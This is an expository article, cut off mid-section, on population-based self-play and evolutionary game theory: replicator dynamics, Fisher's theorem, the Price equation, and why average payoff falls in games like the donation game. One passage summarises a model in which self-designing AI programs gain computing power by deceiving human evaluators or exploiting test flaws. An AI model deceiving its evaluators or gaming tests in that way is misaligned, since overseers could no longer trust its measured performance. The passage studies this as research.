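# Average payoff and cooperation when learning agents train against one another in populations

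## What is population-based self-play, and which average is meant?

In population-based self-play, artificial agents learn by playing against other members of a group, and copies of the better agents replace the worse ones. The method's best-known successes are in competitive games. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained thirty agents together on the Capture the Flag mode of the video game Quake III Arena, and the agents eventually won more often than strong human players (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018).

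Biologists have studied much the same process for longer. In evolutionary game theory, individuals play against one another and pass on their strategies at a rate that depends on how well those strategies did. In both fields, the process discards strategies that do worse than others in the population. This doesn't always raise the average payoff, because an agent can get ahead of the others by lowering their payoffs. Whether the average rises depends on the game and on which average is meant.

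### Payoffs, shares and equilibrium

Suppose agents meet in pairs and each follows one of $n$ strategies. The payoff matrix $A$ lists the results: the entry $a_{ij}$ is what an agent playing strategy $i$ earns against an agent playing strategy $j$. Write $x_i$ for the share of the population that plays $i$. If agents meet at random, strategy $i$ earns $(Ax)_i = \sum_j a_{ij}x_j$ per meeting, and the average payoff of the whole population is

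$$x^{\top}Ax = \sum_i x_i\,(Ax)_i .$$

Payoff is what an agent earns in play. Fitness is the rate at which others copy its strategy. The two coincide only if copying is proportional to payoff, which is the assumption behind the standard model, the replicator dynamics:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\left[(Ax)_i - x^{\top}Ax\right].$$

A strategy that earns more than the population average gains share, and one that earns less loses it.

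A best response is a strategy that earns the most possible against given opponents. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others, so nobody gains by changing alone. A player may also randomise, and the probabilities they use are called a mixed strategy. The same vector $x$ can represent one player who randomises or a population whose members each play one fixed strategy. In a population, $x$ is an equilibrium when no strategy earns more against $x$ than the average $x^{\top}Ax$. This condition sets no minimum for the average, and in some equilibria everyone earns very little.

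### Four games

In the donation game each player decides whether to pay a cost $c$ in order to give the other player a benefit $b$, with $b$ greater than $c$. The rows and columns run in the order cooperate, defect, and the matrix on the right takes $b=3$ and $c=1$:

$$\begin{pmatrix} b-c & -c\\ b & 0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\qquad\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1\\ 3 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

Defecting earns $c$ more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Universal defection is thus the only Nash equilibrium, and it pays 0 where universal cooperation would pay $b-c$. If a share $x$ of the population cooperates, the average payoff works out at exactly $x(b-c)$. This is the simplest kind of prisoner's dilemma. Other versions keep the same ordering of the four payoffs with different numbers: Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Agent Interaction in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cost-efficient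 Generalization*, use 3 and 0 in the top row and 5 and 1 in the bottom one. Their matrices for the next two games are

$$\text{stag hunt: }\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0\\ 2 & 2\end{pmatrix}\qquad\qquad\text{hawk-dove: }\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2\\ 5 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

In the stag hunt, hunting stag (first row) gives a payoff of 4 if the other player does the same and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare always gives 2. Everyone hunting stag and everyone hunting hare are both equilibria. In a population, stag hunters do better than hare hunters only when they make up more than half.

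In hawk-dove, which Chen and colleagues list as chicken, a dove (first row) shares or yields and a hawk fights. A hawk does well against doves but very badly against other hawks. With these numbers, the population settles at half hawks and half doves, and both types earn 2.5 on average, although a population of only doves would earn 3.

Rock-paper-scissors, with rows and columns in that order and 1 for a win, has the matrix

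$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 & 1\\ 1 & 0 & -1\\ -1 & 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

Its only equilibrium is for each player to play all three actions with equal probability. It is a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. The first three games are general-sum, meaning that the players' payoffs need not be equal or opposite.

### Two meanings of "symmetric"

A two-player game has two payoff matrices, $A$ for the row player and $B$ for the column player. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, give the usual definition that a game is symmetric if both players have the same strategies and $A = B^{\top}$. The players are then interchangeable, so a single matrix describes the game. All four games above are symmetric.

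A different property is that both players always receive the same amount, $A = B$. Together, the two conditions give $A = A^{\top}$, a matrix equal to its own transpose, which mathematicians also call symmetric. An example is pure coordination, where both players get 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. None of the four matrices above is symmetric in this sense. In the donation game, for example, when a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets $-c$ and the defector gets $b$.

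The prisoner's dilemma is a symmetric game with an asymmetric payoff matrix, and much confusion about rising averages comes from mixing up these two senses of "symmetric". Fisher's theorem of natural selection guarantees a rising average for equal-payoff games, which have symmetric matrices. Someone who reads that the theorem holds in the "symmetric" case may wrongly infer that selection should also raise the average in the prisoner's dilemma.

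The transpose test works only for games with interchangeable players, so a matrix can also pass it when the players' payoffs differ. In an example from Wellman and colleagues, two people want to go to a concert together but disagree over Bach or Stravinsky. The row player's matrix has 3 and 2 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it equals its transpose. The column player's matrix has 2 and 3 on the diagonal, so the two players' payoffs differ whenever they choose the same concert.

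### From moves to whole strategies

A row of the matrix can represent a rule for choosing moves instead of a single move. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet many times, and each can base its next move on what has happened so far. The simplest rules are reactive strategies, which are defined by the probability $p$ of cooperating after the other player cooperated and the probability $q$ of cooperating after the other player defected. The difference $r = p - q$ is the degree of reciprocity. Always defect (ALLD) has $p=q=0$ and always cooperate (ALLC) has $p=q=1$, so both ignore the other player's moves and have $r=0$. Tit-for-tat (TFT) cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, so $p=1$, $q=0$ and $r=1$. Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) keeps $p=1$ but sets $q$ somewhat above zero, so it sometimes forgives a defection.

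Repetition can change what kind of game it is. Over ten rounds of the donation game with $b=3$ and $c=1$, two TFT players earn 20 each. A TFT player who meets ALLD loses 1 in the first round and nothing after that, while the defector collects 3 once. Restricted to these two strategies, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 20 & -1\\ 3 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

which has the structure of a stag hunt, with one equilibrium at each end.

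In machine learning, a row of the payoff matrix can also stand for a trained neural network, called a policy, and each entry for its average result in matches against another network. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting game between policies the meta-game. Unlike in the textbook games, nobody has the full matrix in advance, because training keeps adding rows.

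### Three ways to train a population

The terminology is inconsistent. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, uses "population based training" for any training against a set of different policies, while others reserve the phrase for one particular copying procedure. It is therefore safer to identify a procedure by what it does than by its name.

**Copying with variation.** *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced this procedure. It starts a number of networks in parallel, each with its own weights and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). Each network trains for a while by ordinary gradient descent, and the program then measures its score. If the score is poor, the program replaces the network's weights and settings with those of a better one, changes the settings a little at random, and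 continues training. At the end, it returns the network with the best score.

In that work the scores came from outside the population, from Atari games or the quality of translations for instance, so a higher score was simply a better result. When the score comes from matches within the population it becomes relative, and what copying pushes up is standing among one's peers. The exact rule varies a good deal:

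- In *Accelerating and Improving AlphaZero Using Population Based Training* (2020), sixteen Go-playing agents pair off at random, and the top 20% overwrite the bottom 20%.
- In *Sample Factory* (2020), an agent whose win rate falls below half that of the best agent receives the best agent's weights.
- *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman* (2024), which calls its system "population-based self-play", has five learning agents and three fixed rule-based ones. A learner that wins less than 45% of its games becomes a candidate for replacement by one of the other learners.

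None of these systems copies agents in proportion to their payoff. In the Pommerman system, an agent that wins 46% of its games is as safe from replacement as one that wins 70%. A higher payoff therefore doesn't always mean higher fitness, and the replicator equation is at best a rough guide.

**Gradient updates against sampled members.** Each agent keeps its own weights and improves them slightly after each batch of games against co-players sampled from the population. In the Capture the Flag work, the sampling favoured agents of similar skill, so that match outcomes were uncertain enough to learn from. Each agent's gradient updates raised its expected reward, a learned weighting of game points. Meanwhile, a slower process replaced weak agents with mutated copies of better ones, selecting for the probability of winning.

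A naive learner takes gradient steps to increase its own reward against its current co-players, treating them as a fixed part of the environment. But the co-players are learning too, and Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* that every improvement in one agent's policy changes the environment for the others. A step that would have raised an agent's reward against an earlier population may not raise it against the current one, and no term in the update accounts for the step's effect on other agents.

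**Best responses to a growing pool.** The third procedure keeps every past policy in a pool. It computes a Nash equilibrium of the meta-game among them, trains a new policy to do as well as possible against that equilibrium mixture, and adds the new policy to the pool. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. The pool starts with only rock. The best response is paper, which is added to the pool. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to always play paper, so the next best response is scissors. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium is to play each with equal probability. No policy beats this mixture, so the procedure has solved the full game.

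With exact best responses, this procedure is the double oracle algorithm. When reinforcement learning approximates the best responses, it becomes policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which also runs on general-sum games. PSRO trains each new policy to increase its payoff against the equilibrium mixture of earlier policies. The payoffs that policies in the pool earn from one another affect this objective only through the equilibrium.

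### Three averages

Unless another average is named, "average payoff" means the average against the current population, $x^{\top}Ax$, where the agents being measured are also the opponents. A second measure is $x^{\top}Ay$, the average payoff against a fixed panel of opponents with shares $y$. A third is $\max_i (Ax)_i$, the payoff of the best member against the current population, which is close to what a laboratory wants if it plans to keep one network and delete the rest.

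In a symmetric zero-sum game, the first of these averages is always zero. Swapping the players flips the sign of the payoff, so $A^{\top}=-A$. Since $x^{\top}Ax$ is a number, it equals its own transpose, $x^{\top}A^{\top}x$, which is $-x^{\top}Ax$, so it must be zero. Every win inside the population is another player's loss inside the population. A population of chess beginners averages a score of 50% against itself, as does a population of grandmasters.

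*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes games where skill is a single number, and calls a game transitive if each agent $v$ has a rating $f(v)$ and earns $f(v)-f(w)$ against an agent $w$. If every agent starts at a rating of 0 and trains until it reaches 2, the average payoff against the current population is 0 before and after training, but the average against a frozen panel of the original agents rises from 0 to 2. The best member's payoff against its peers rises when one agent pulls ahead and returns to 0 when the others catch up, so it measures that agent's lead and is a poor measure of progress.

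Serious evaluations therefore use outside opponents. Jaderberg and colleagues rated their Capture the Flag agents in a tournament with scripted bots and human players. They also had two professional games testers practise against one fixed pair of agents, and after twelve hours the testers were winning only 25% of games. In *Sample Factory*, the best agent from self-play played 100 matches against the best agent trained against scripted bots, winning 78, losing 3 and tying 19. The agent in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) held the top of a public ladder for two months. It had trained by self-play without a population, which suggests that a population is not always necessary for skill, at least with enough computing power.

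A frozen panel can also mislead when a game has cycles. If the panel always plays rock and the population moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, the panel average goes 0, 1, −1, 0. An observer who stopped watching at the second step would report great progress. Balduzzi and colleagues set out to fix this problem. Plain self-play, in which an agent trains against its own latest version, relies on the assumption that beating the latest version means beating the earlier ones as well. That is false in games with cycles, where the agent can repeat the same sequence of strategies indefinitely. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game of this kind is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, in which each agent's wins and losses cancel over the whole range of opponents.

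Their remedy is to measure populations instead of agents. Two populations play a zero-sum game in which each side picks a mixture of its own members, and the measure is the payoff at equilibrium. Adding members never makes a population worse by this measure. They then tested a variant of PSRO in which each agent with weight in the equilibrium trains only against the members it beats or ties. The tests used two games of dividing limited resources, both with many cycles. By the population measure, the variant outperformed the alternatives in both games, and self-play came last. But that comparison counted only self-play's final agent. When they counted every agent that self-play had produced along the way, it still came last in one game, but in the other (Colonel Blotto, with ten coins to spread over three areas) it slightly beat two of the pool-based methods, so part of its poor result was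 due to later agents forgetting what earlier ones had learned.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that, in games people actually play, cycles are plentiful at middling skill and become rarer towards the top. They prove that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies, though no sensible person would play them. They also show, in a simplified model with layers of skill, that steady progress is guaranteed if the population is large enough to cover its current layer. If they are right, a varied population of adequate size will mostly improve, and a varied outside panel is a decent way to detect that improvement.

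All of that concerns zero-sum games, where the population's own average carries no information. In general-sum games it does carry information, and it can flatly contradict the frozen panel. Here are three populations in the donation game with $b=3$ and $c=1$, and a panel made up of unconditional cooperators:

| Population | Average against itself | Average against frozen cooperators | Best member, against the population |
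|---|---|---|---|
| All cooperate | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Half cooperate | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| All defect | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The defectors score highest of the three populations against the panel but have the lowest population average. Both figures are correct, because the panel score measures how well agents exploit a particular set of strangers, while the population average measures how well they do when they play each other.

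Anyone who tests for cooperation has to choose between these or use both. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, used both in a contest for agents built on language models. In "visitor" scenarios, a lone entrant joined a majority of background players it had never met, which is close to a frozen panel. In "resident" scenarios, copies of the entrant formed the majority, so the result depended largely on how the copies interacted with one another. The organisers scored cooperation rather than raw payoff, which keeps an agent from ranking first by exploiting others. Some entrants did moderately well at negotiation but struggled where cooperation required persuading others or enforcing a norm.

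## What does Fisher's theorem guarantee?

When agents in a population copy its better members, their average payoff is certain to rise only under particular conditions. Ronald Fisher, a British statistician and biologist, published his "fundamental theorem of natural selection" in 1930. In one of his two wordings, the fitness of a species increases at a rate "equal to the genetic variance in fitness". Since a variance is never negative, this seems to imply that a population's average fitness never falls. Fisher compared the theorem to the second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy of an isolated system never decreases. If the theorem applied to every game, the agents' average payoff would always rise. The proofs that it rises under particular conditions are short enough to show what those conditions do.

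### Two readings of the theorem

Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, wrote that it had long been a mystery how Fisher derived the theorem and exactly what he meant by it. Many biologists had read it broadly, to mean that a population's mean fitness never falls. This reading came largely from Fisher's quarrel with the geneticist Sewall Wright, who pictured evolution as movement over a landscape of hills and valleys. It survived even though biologists already had models in which mean fitness falls.

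Price's reading was narrower, and Warren Ewens and A. W. F. Edwards later defended versions of it. On this reading, the change in mean fitness that comes directly from natural selection changing gene frequencies equals the genetic variance in fitness. Other causes can also change mean fitness. A drought that lowers every animal's fitness can reduce mean fitness by more than selection raises it that year, and the theorem still holds.

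"Genetic variance" here means additive genetic variance, the part of the variance in fitness predicted by adding up the average effects of single genes. Sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes, so only this part counts. Agents that copy whole strategies don't break them up, so the full variance in fitness between strategies counts.

In *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, Grafen points out that Fisher had placed his result inside a larger model, with further terms for a deteriorating environment and for crowding. Grafen extends that model into a formula for the total change, in which population size can vary and mutation supplies new variance. So the narrow reading fits what Fisher was doing, but it also makes the theorem less useful for prediction. Price thought the theorem was correct but was disappointed in it. Predicting whether the average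 will rise requires the total change, including the parts that selection does not directly cause.

### When fitness is fixed

The total is easy to calculate if each strategy $i$ has a fitness $f_i$ that doesn't depend on who else is in the population. This is the situation of agents that each play an Atari game alone, or that play only against a frozen panel. Write $\bar f=\sum_i x_i f_i$ for the mean. Under the replicator dynamics each share changes at the rate $x_i(f_i-\bar f)$, so

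$$\frac{d\bar f}{dt}=\sum_i f_i\,x_i\,(f_i-\bar f)=\sum_i x_i f_i^2-\bar f^{\,2}=\mathrm{Var}(f).$$

The last step uses the definition of variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. If half the population has fitness 2 and half has fitness 1, the variance is 0.25 and the mean rises at a rate of 0.25. If only a tenth has fitness 2 and the rest has fitness 1, the rate is 0.09. Selection is slow when good strategies are rare, and it stops when everyone is equally fit.

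Bratus, Drozhzhin and Yakushkina (2022), in *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics*, give this proof as the simplest mathematical form of Fisher's theorem. They also show that the ratio between the shares of any two strategies changes exponentially, at a rate equal to the difference in their fitness, so the fittest strategy present at the start eventually takes over. Its starting share affects only how long this takes. They warn that the steady rise in average fitness generally fails in more complex systems.

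### When both players receive the same payoff

In a game, fitness isn't fixed, because a strategy's payoff depends on its opponents. If copying is proportional to payoff, the fitness of strategy $i$ is $(Ax)_i$ and the mean is $x^{\top}Ax$. Writing $\dot x$ for the vector of rates $dx_i/dt$, the product rule splits the change in the mean into two parts:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,x^{\top}Ax=\underbrace{\dot x^{\top}Ax}_{\text{shares change}}+\underbrace{x^{\top}A\,\dot x}_{\text{payoffs change}}$$

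The share part holds every strategy's payoff fixed and counts only the shift towards strategies that earn more. It equals the variance in payoff, as calculated above. The payoff part counts how payoffs change when strategies face different opponents.

Now suppose the game is an equal-payoff game, so that $A=A^{\top}$. The payoff part is a single number and therefore equals its own transpose, $\dot x^{\top}A^{\top}x$. Since $A^{\top}=A$, this is $\dot x^{\top}Ax$, which is the share part again. Both parts equal the variance, and

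$$\frac{d}{dt}\,x^{\top}Ax=2\,\mathrm{Var}(Ax).$$

In an equal-payoff game, where both partners earn the same from each interaction, the average payoff rises until all the strategies still in use earn the same. It rises at twice the variance in payoffs because, when a strategy with an above-average payoff spreads, the average goes up as more agents use it and goes up by the same amount again as more agents meet it. When partners' payoffs differ, the part of the change that comes from shifts in the share of agents using each strategy still equals the variance, but the part that comes from changes in the strategies' payoffs can be negative and outweigh it.

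Fisher's own subject, natural selection, belongs to this case. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) describes the standard model of selection on a single gene as an equal-payoff game between versions of the gene. Each animal inherits one copy of the gene from each parent, and its chance of survival depends on which two versions it has, but not on which parent supplied which. The two copies survive or die together, so they always receive the same payoff.

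The factor of two disappears if we measure variance across animals instead of genes. With random mating, an animal's two genes are independent draws, so the variance of their summed effects is twice the variance for a single gene. This is the additive genetic variance, and mean fitness rises at exactly that rate, as Fisher wrote.

Motoo Kimura, a Japanese population geneticist, added a result about the direction of change in 1958. His maximum principle is that, in an equal-payoff game, the replicator dynamics move the population in the direction in which average payoff rises fastest. This depends on a particular way of measuring how far the population has moved. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2016), in *Riemannian Game Dynamics*, express the principle as a maximisation problem. Let $z_i$ be the rate at which the share of strategy $i$ changes. Then the replicator dynamics solve

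$$\max_z\ \sum_i (Ax)_i\,z_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i z_i=0,\qquad \sum_i \frac{z_i^2}{x_i}=\mathrm{Var}(Ax).$$

The sum being maximised is half the rate at which average payoff rises. The last condition fixes the length of the step, and it counts a change to a rare strategy as longer than the same change to a common one. Adding one percentage point to a strategy with a 1% share contributes fifty times as much to this length as adding it to a strategy with a 50% share. Using ordinary straight-line distance instead gives a different steepest path, which Mertikopoulos and Sandholm call the projection dynamics, but average payoff still rises along it.

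In equal-payoff games, average payoff can rise without proportional copying. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that it increases under any continuous process that always moves the population towards a better reply to its current state. This matters because the training systems described earlier copy by rank or by threshold. The exact rate of increase, twice the variance, does depend on proportional copying.

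### One generation at a time

That result also assumes continuous change, but training programs copy agents in rounds, and a single round can change the population a great deal. The Price equation covers this case. Harris (2026) uses it in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* to prove a one-generation version of Fisher's theorem.

Let $f_i$ be the fitness of strategy $i$ now and $f_i'$ its fitness in the next generation. Copying in proportion to fitness changes the share $x_i$ to $x_i'=x_if_i/\bar f$, and the new mean is $\sum_i x_i'f_i'$. Subtracting the old mean and rearranging gives

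$$\bar f'-\bar f=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\bar f}+\sum_i x_i'\,(f_i'-f_i).$$

The variance term is how much mean fitness would rise if each strategy's fitness stayed the same. The other term is the average change in each strategy's fitness, weighted by the strategies' new shares of the population. If fitness is fixed and copying is exact, this second term is zero and mean fitness can't fall. The equation holds for any game, including games in which mean fitness collapses, because it only splits the change into these two parts. It doesn't limit how negative the second term can be.

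Take an equal-payoff game in which two agents earn 2 each if both choose option A, 1 each if both choose option B, and nothing if they choose differently:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

When A and B have equal shares of the population, A-players earn 1, B-players earn 0.5, and the average is 0.75. After one round of copying in proportion to payoff, two thirds of the population play A. A-players now earn 1.33, B-players earn 0.33, and the average is 1.00. The variance term accounts for $0.0625/0.75\approx 0.083$ of the 0.25 increase. The other 0.167 comes from the change in payoffs. A-players earn more because they meet more A-players, and this outweighs what B-players lose.

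The payoff change contributes twice as much as the variance here because of the size of the step. In continuous time the two contributions would have been equal. In an equal-payoff game, the payoff-change term equals the variance term plus $\delta^{\top}A\,\delta$, where $\delta$ is the vector of changes in the shares. The share of A rises by one sixth and the share of B falls by one sixth, so the extra term is $3/36\approx 0.083$. This term shrinks with the square of the step, so it becomes negligible when the steps are very small.

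The outcome is different if only a fifth of the population plays A at the start:

| Generation | Share playing A | Average payoff | Share playing A | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.59 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 1.97 | 0.002 | 1.00 |

The average payoff rises in every generation from both starting points. From the lower one, where a fifth of the population plays A, it approaches 1, half of what the agents could earn if they all played A. A-players do better than B-players only when they make up more than a third of the population. At exactly one third, the average is 0.67, its lowest possible value. The population that starts at a fifth would have to pass through that low point to reach the better outcome, so a process that always raises the average can't get it there.

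Bratus and colleagues give the general rule for matrices with positive numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The strategy with the largest product of diagonal payoff and starting share wins. Here B wins, because its product is $1\times 0.8 = 0.8$ and A's is $2\times 0.2 = 0.4$. So even where the theorem fully applies, it guarantees only that average payoff improves, and the population may stop at a local maximum far below the best one.

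Large steps can also break the guarantee. Suppose two agents earn 1 each if they choose different jobs and nothing if they choose the same one, and 60% of the population does the first job. Those agents earn 0.4 on average, the others earn 0.6, and the population average is 0.48. If every agent switches at once to the job that earns more, they all do the same job and the average falls to 0. In this game, $\delta^{\top}A\,\delta$ is negative, and a large enough step makes it outweigh the first-order gain. Proportional copying from the same start leads to an even split and an average of 0.5. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that in equal-payoff games proportional copying also raises the average in discrete time, so the danger comes from cruder rules, such as everyone copying the best.

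### Copying errors

The discussion so far has assumed exact copying. Harris shows that copying errors can lower mean fitness even when each type's fitness is fixed. In his version of the Price equation, the term for changes in fitness measures how the average fitness of each type's offspring differs from the parent's. Most random changes to something that works make it worse, so this term is usually negative.

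For example, suppose a good strategy has fitness 2, a bad one has fitness 1, and one in ten copies of the good strategy turns into the bad one by mistake. If everyone starts with the good strategy, fitness has no variance, so selection can't raise the mean, and copying errors lower it from 2 to 1.9 in the first generation. The mean keeps falling toward 1.8, where a fifth of the population has the bad strategy and selection adds 0.089 per generation, exactly offsetting the loss from copying errors.

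Errors can also change which type wins. Harris considers a bell-shaped peak of fitness over $d$ traits, with height $f_{\max}$ and width $s$, where each offspring differs from its parent by a random amount of typical size $\sigma$. In the long run, the mean fitness of a population on this peak is

$$f_{\max}\left(\frac{2}{2+\nu+\sqrt{\nu^2+4\nu}}\right)^{d/2},\qquad \nu=\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}.$$

With two traits, a population on a peak of height 10 that is only as wide as a typical error has a mean fitness of about 3.8, while a population on a peak of height 6 that is ten times as wide has a mean fitness of about 5.4. The population on the lower peak grows faster and takes over because most of its offspring are still fairly fit. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and Harris cites experiments with viruses that confirmed it.

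Population-based training deliberately introduces this kind of variation by randomly changing the settings of copied networks. A laboratory that keeps only the best network at the end avoids most of the harm, but the variation still lowers the population's average payoff.

### Programs that design their successors

Harris builds a separate model for AI systems that write their own successors, because random error describes them poorly. Programs form an infinite tree in which each program has some probability of designing each of its possible successors. A successor can differ completely from its parent, and the population never returns to an earlier program. Humans control fitness, which in this model is the amount of computing power they give to each program's descendants.

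Fitness need not rise in this set-up. In the simplest counterexample, each program designs exactly one successor, and each successor is worse than the last. Without competition to stop the decline, mean fitness can fall to zero. A program's long-run success depends on what Harris calls its lineage exponent, the average growth factor per generation of all its descendants together. A very fit program that designs poor successors therefore loses to a mediocre one whose descendants do well.

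Harris then looks for conditions under which average fitness does rise. One is that every program has at least a fixed probability $\eta$ of producing a successor as fit as itself. The long-run geometric mean of the population's average fitness is then at least $\eta$ times the highest fitness that any program in the tree can reach. If $\eta$ is 0.1, this lower bound is a tenth of the maximum, and the average can still go up and down forever.

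A stronger condition, "$\eta$-locking", requires every program to have at least probability $\eta$ of producing a locked copy of itself, which from then on makes only copies of itself. If this holds and fitness has an upper limit, mean fitness converges to the highest reachable value. To prove this, Harris picks any level slightly below that value. Some program's fitness exceeds the level, and its locked copies multiply at a rate above it. Programs outside the group of locked copies above the level can't keep up, because the fittest of them always lose at least a fraction $\eta$ of their offspring to the group. The group's share of the population therefore approaches 100%.

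If fitness has no upper limit, its mean can grow enormously while most programs are useless. Each new design may be so fit that it swamps all earlier locked copies, even though most of its own successors have zero fitness. The mean then depends on a minority of extremely successful programs.

Rising fitness is also desirable only if fitness measures something desirable. Harris supposes that a program's fitness is the sum of its real capability and its skill at deceiving human evaluators, and that programs pass on the two traits independently. Under $\eta$-locking with bounded fitness, both traits rise to their maximum. He suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement, which would remove the advantage of deceiving people, although programs might still exploit flaws in the tests.

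The convergence result assumes that each program's fitness doesn't depend on which other programs are running. Harris leaves out strategic interaction between programs, but it matters a lot in the game with options A and B. Copying in that game is exact, so every copy is a locked copy, and payoffs are at most 2. The population that starts with a fifth playing A still ends at a payoff of 1, because exact copies of the better strategy earn very little while they are rare.

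## What happens to the average when one player's gain can be another's loss?

In an equal-payoff game, whatever makes a strategy earn more also makes its partners earn more. In most other games, a strategy can earn more while its partners earn less. In the donation game, for example, a defector earns more than a cooperator would in the same position, but its partner earns less. Copying still favours the strategy that earns more, but as defectors spread, players more often meet opponents who leave them with less. A short formula gives the balance between these two effects for any payoff matrix.

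### What a strategy earns and what its opponents earn

The change in average payoff has a share part and a payoff part. In every game, the share part equals the variance in payoffs. Only the payoff part needs recalculating, because it relied on the assumption that $A=A^{\top}$.

Write $\pi_i=(Ax)_i$ for what strategy $i$ earns, and $g_i=(A^{\top}x)_i=\sum_j x_ja_{ji}$ for what opponents earn, on average, when they meet an agent playing $i$. Both have the same population mean, $\bar\pi=x^{\top}Ax$, because every payoff that someone earns is also a payoff earned against someone. Under the replicator dynamics, the payoff part is

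$$x^{\top}A\,\dot x=\sum_i g_i\,\dot x_i=\sum_i x_i\,g_i\,(\pi_i-\bar\pi)=\mathrm{Cov}(\pi,g).$$

The covariance is positive if strategies that earn more than average also tend to leave their opponents with more than average, and negative if they tend to leave them with less. Adding the two parts gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,x^{\top}Ax=\mathrm{Var}(Ax)+\mathrm{Cov}(Ax,\,A^{\top}x).$$

In an equal-payoff game, $g=\pi$, so the covariance equals the variance and the rate is $2\,\mathrm{Var}(Ax)$, as before. In a symmetric zero-sum game, $g=-\pi$, so the covariance cancels the variance and the average stays at zero.

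The right-hand side also equals $\mathrm{Cov}(\pi,\pi+g)$, where $\pi_i+g_i$ is the total that both players earn when one of them plays $i$. The average therefore rises when strategies with higher payoffs also tend to produce a higher total for the pair, and falls when they tend to produce a lower one.

Whether the population's average payoff rises or falls depends on how much opponents' earnings change for each extra unit that a strategy earns. This is the slope of a line fitted through the strategies, $\beta=\mathrm{Cov}(\pi,g)/\mathrm{Var}(\pi)$, and the average changes at the rate $(1+\beta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\pi)$. If opponents lose half a unit for each unit gained, $\beta=-0.5$ and the average still rises, at half the rate it would if opponents were unaffected. It falls only if $\beta$ is below $-1$, which means that opponents lose more than the winner gains.

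*The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Baez, 2021) proves that the variance in fitness still determines how fast a population's composition changes in every game, even when each type's fitness depends on the numbers of all the others. This speed is measured with the Fisher information metric, as in Kimura's maximum principle. A population can therefore evolve quickly while its average fitness stays the same or falls.

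With only two strategies the formula becomes easy to use. Let $x$ be the share of strategy 1, and write $\Delta\pi=\pi_1-\pi_2$ and $\Delta g=g_1-g_2$. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,x^{\top}Ax=x(1-x)\,\Delta\pi\,(\Delta\pi+\Delta g).$$

The sign of this rate doesn't depend on proportional copying. Any gradual process that increases the share of the higher-earning strategy will move the average in the same direction, though at a different speed. With three or more strategies, the copying rule can also affect the direction.

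### The donation game

Let $x$ be the share of cooperators. A cooperator earns $c$ less than a defector, so $\Delta\pi=-c$. Anyone who meets a cooperator earns $b$ more than they would against a defector, so $\Delta g=b$. The variance is $c^2x(1-x)$, the covariance is $-bc\,x(1-x)$, and the average changes at the rate

$$-c\,(b-c)\,x(1-x).$$

This is negative whenever both types are present. The slope $\beta$ is $-b/c$, so with $b=3$ and $c=1$ a defector's opponents lose three units for each unit the defector saves. If $b$ were less than $c$, the same formula would be positive, because helpers would lose more than their opponents gained, and the average payoff would rise as the helpers disappeared.

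A single round of copying shows the two effects separately. In this example, $b=3$, $c=1$, and every payoff includes a baseline of 2 so that nobody's fitness is negative. In a population with 90% cooperators, cooperators earn 3.7, defectors earn 4.7, and the average is 3.800. Copying in proportion to payoff reduces the cooperators' share to 87.6%, and the average falls to 3.753.

In the Price equation for one generation, selection adds $0.09/3.8$, or about $0.024$, to the average payoff because a larger share of agents now use the strategy that earns more. But every agent also now meets more defectors, which lowers the payoffs of both cooperators and defectors by $0.071$. On net, the average falls by $0.047$.

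The same thing happens in each later generation. After ten rounds, cooperators have fallen to 35% of the population and the average payoff is 2.70, falling toward the baseline of 2. Selection's own contribution to the average is positive in every round. An agent never does better by cooperating, so comparing the agents' scores with one another would not reveal that the average is falling.

### The same formula with the matrix split in two

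Bratus and colleagues, in a chapter posted in May 2026, divide the payoff matrix into a symmetric part $B$ and an antisymmetric part $C$:

$$A=B+C,\qquad B=\tfrac12(A+A^{\top}),\qquad C=\tfrac12(A-A^{\top}).$$

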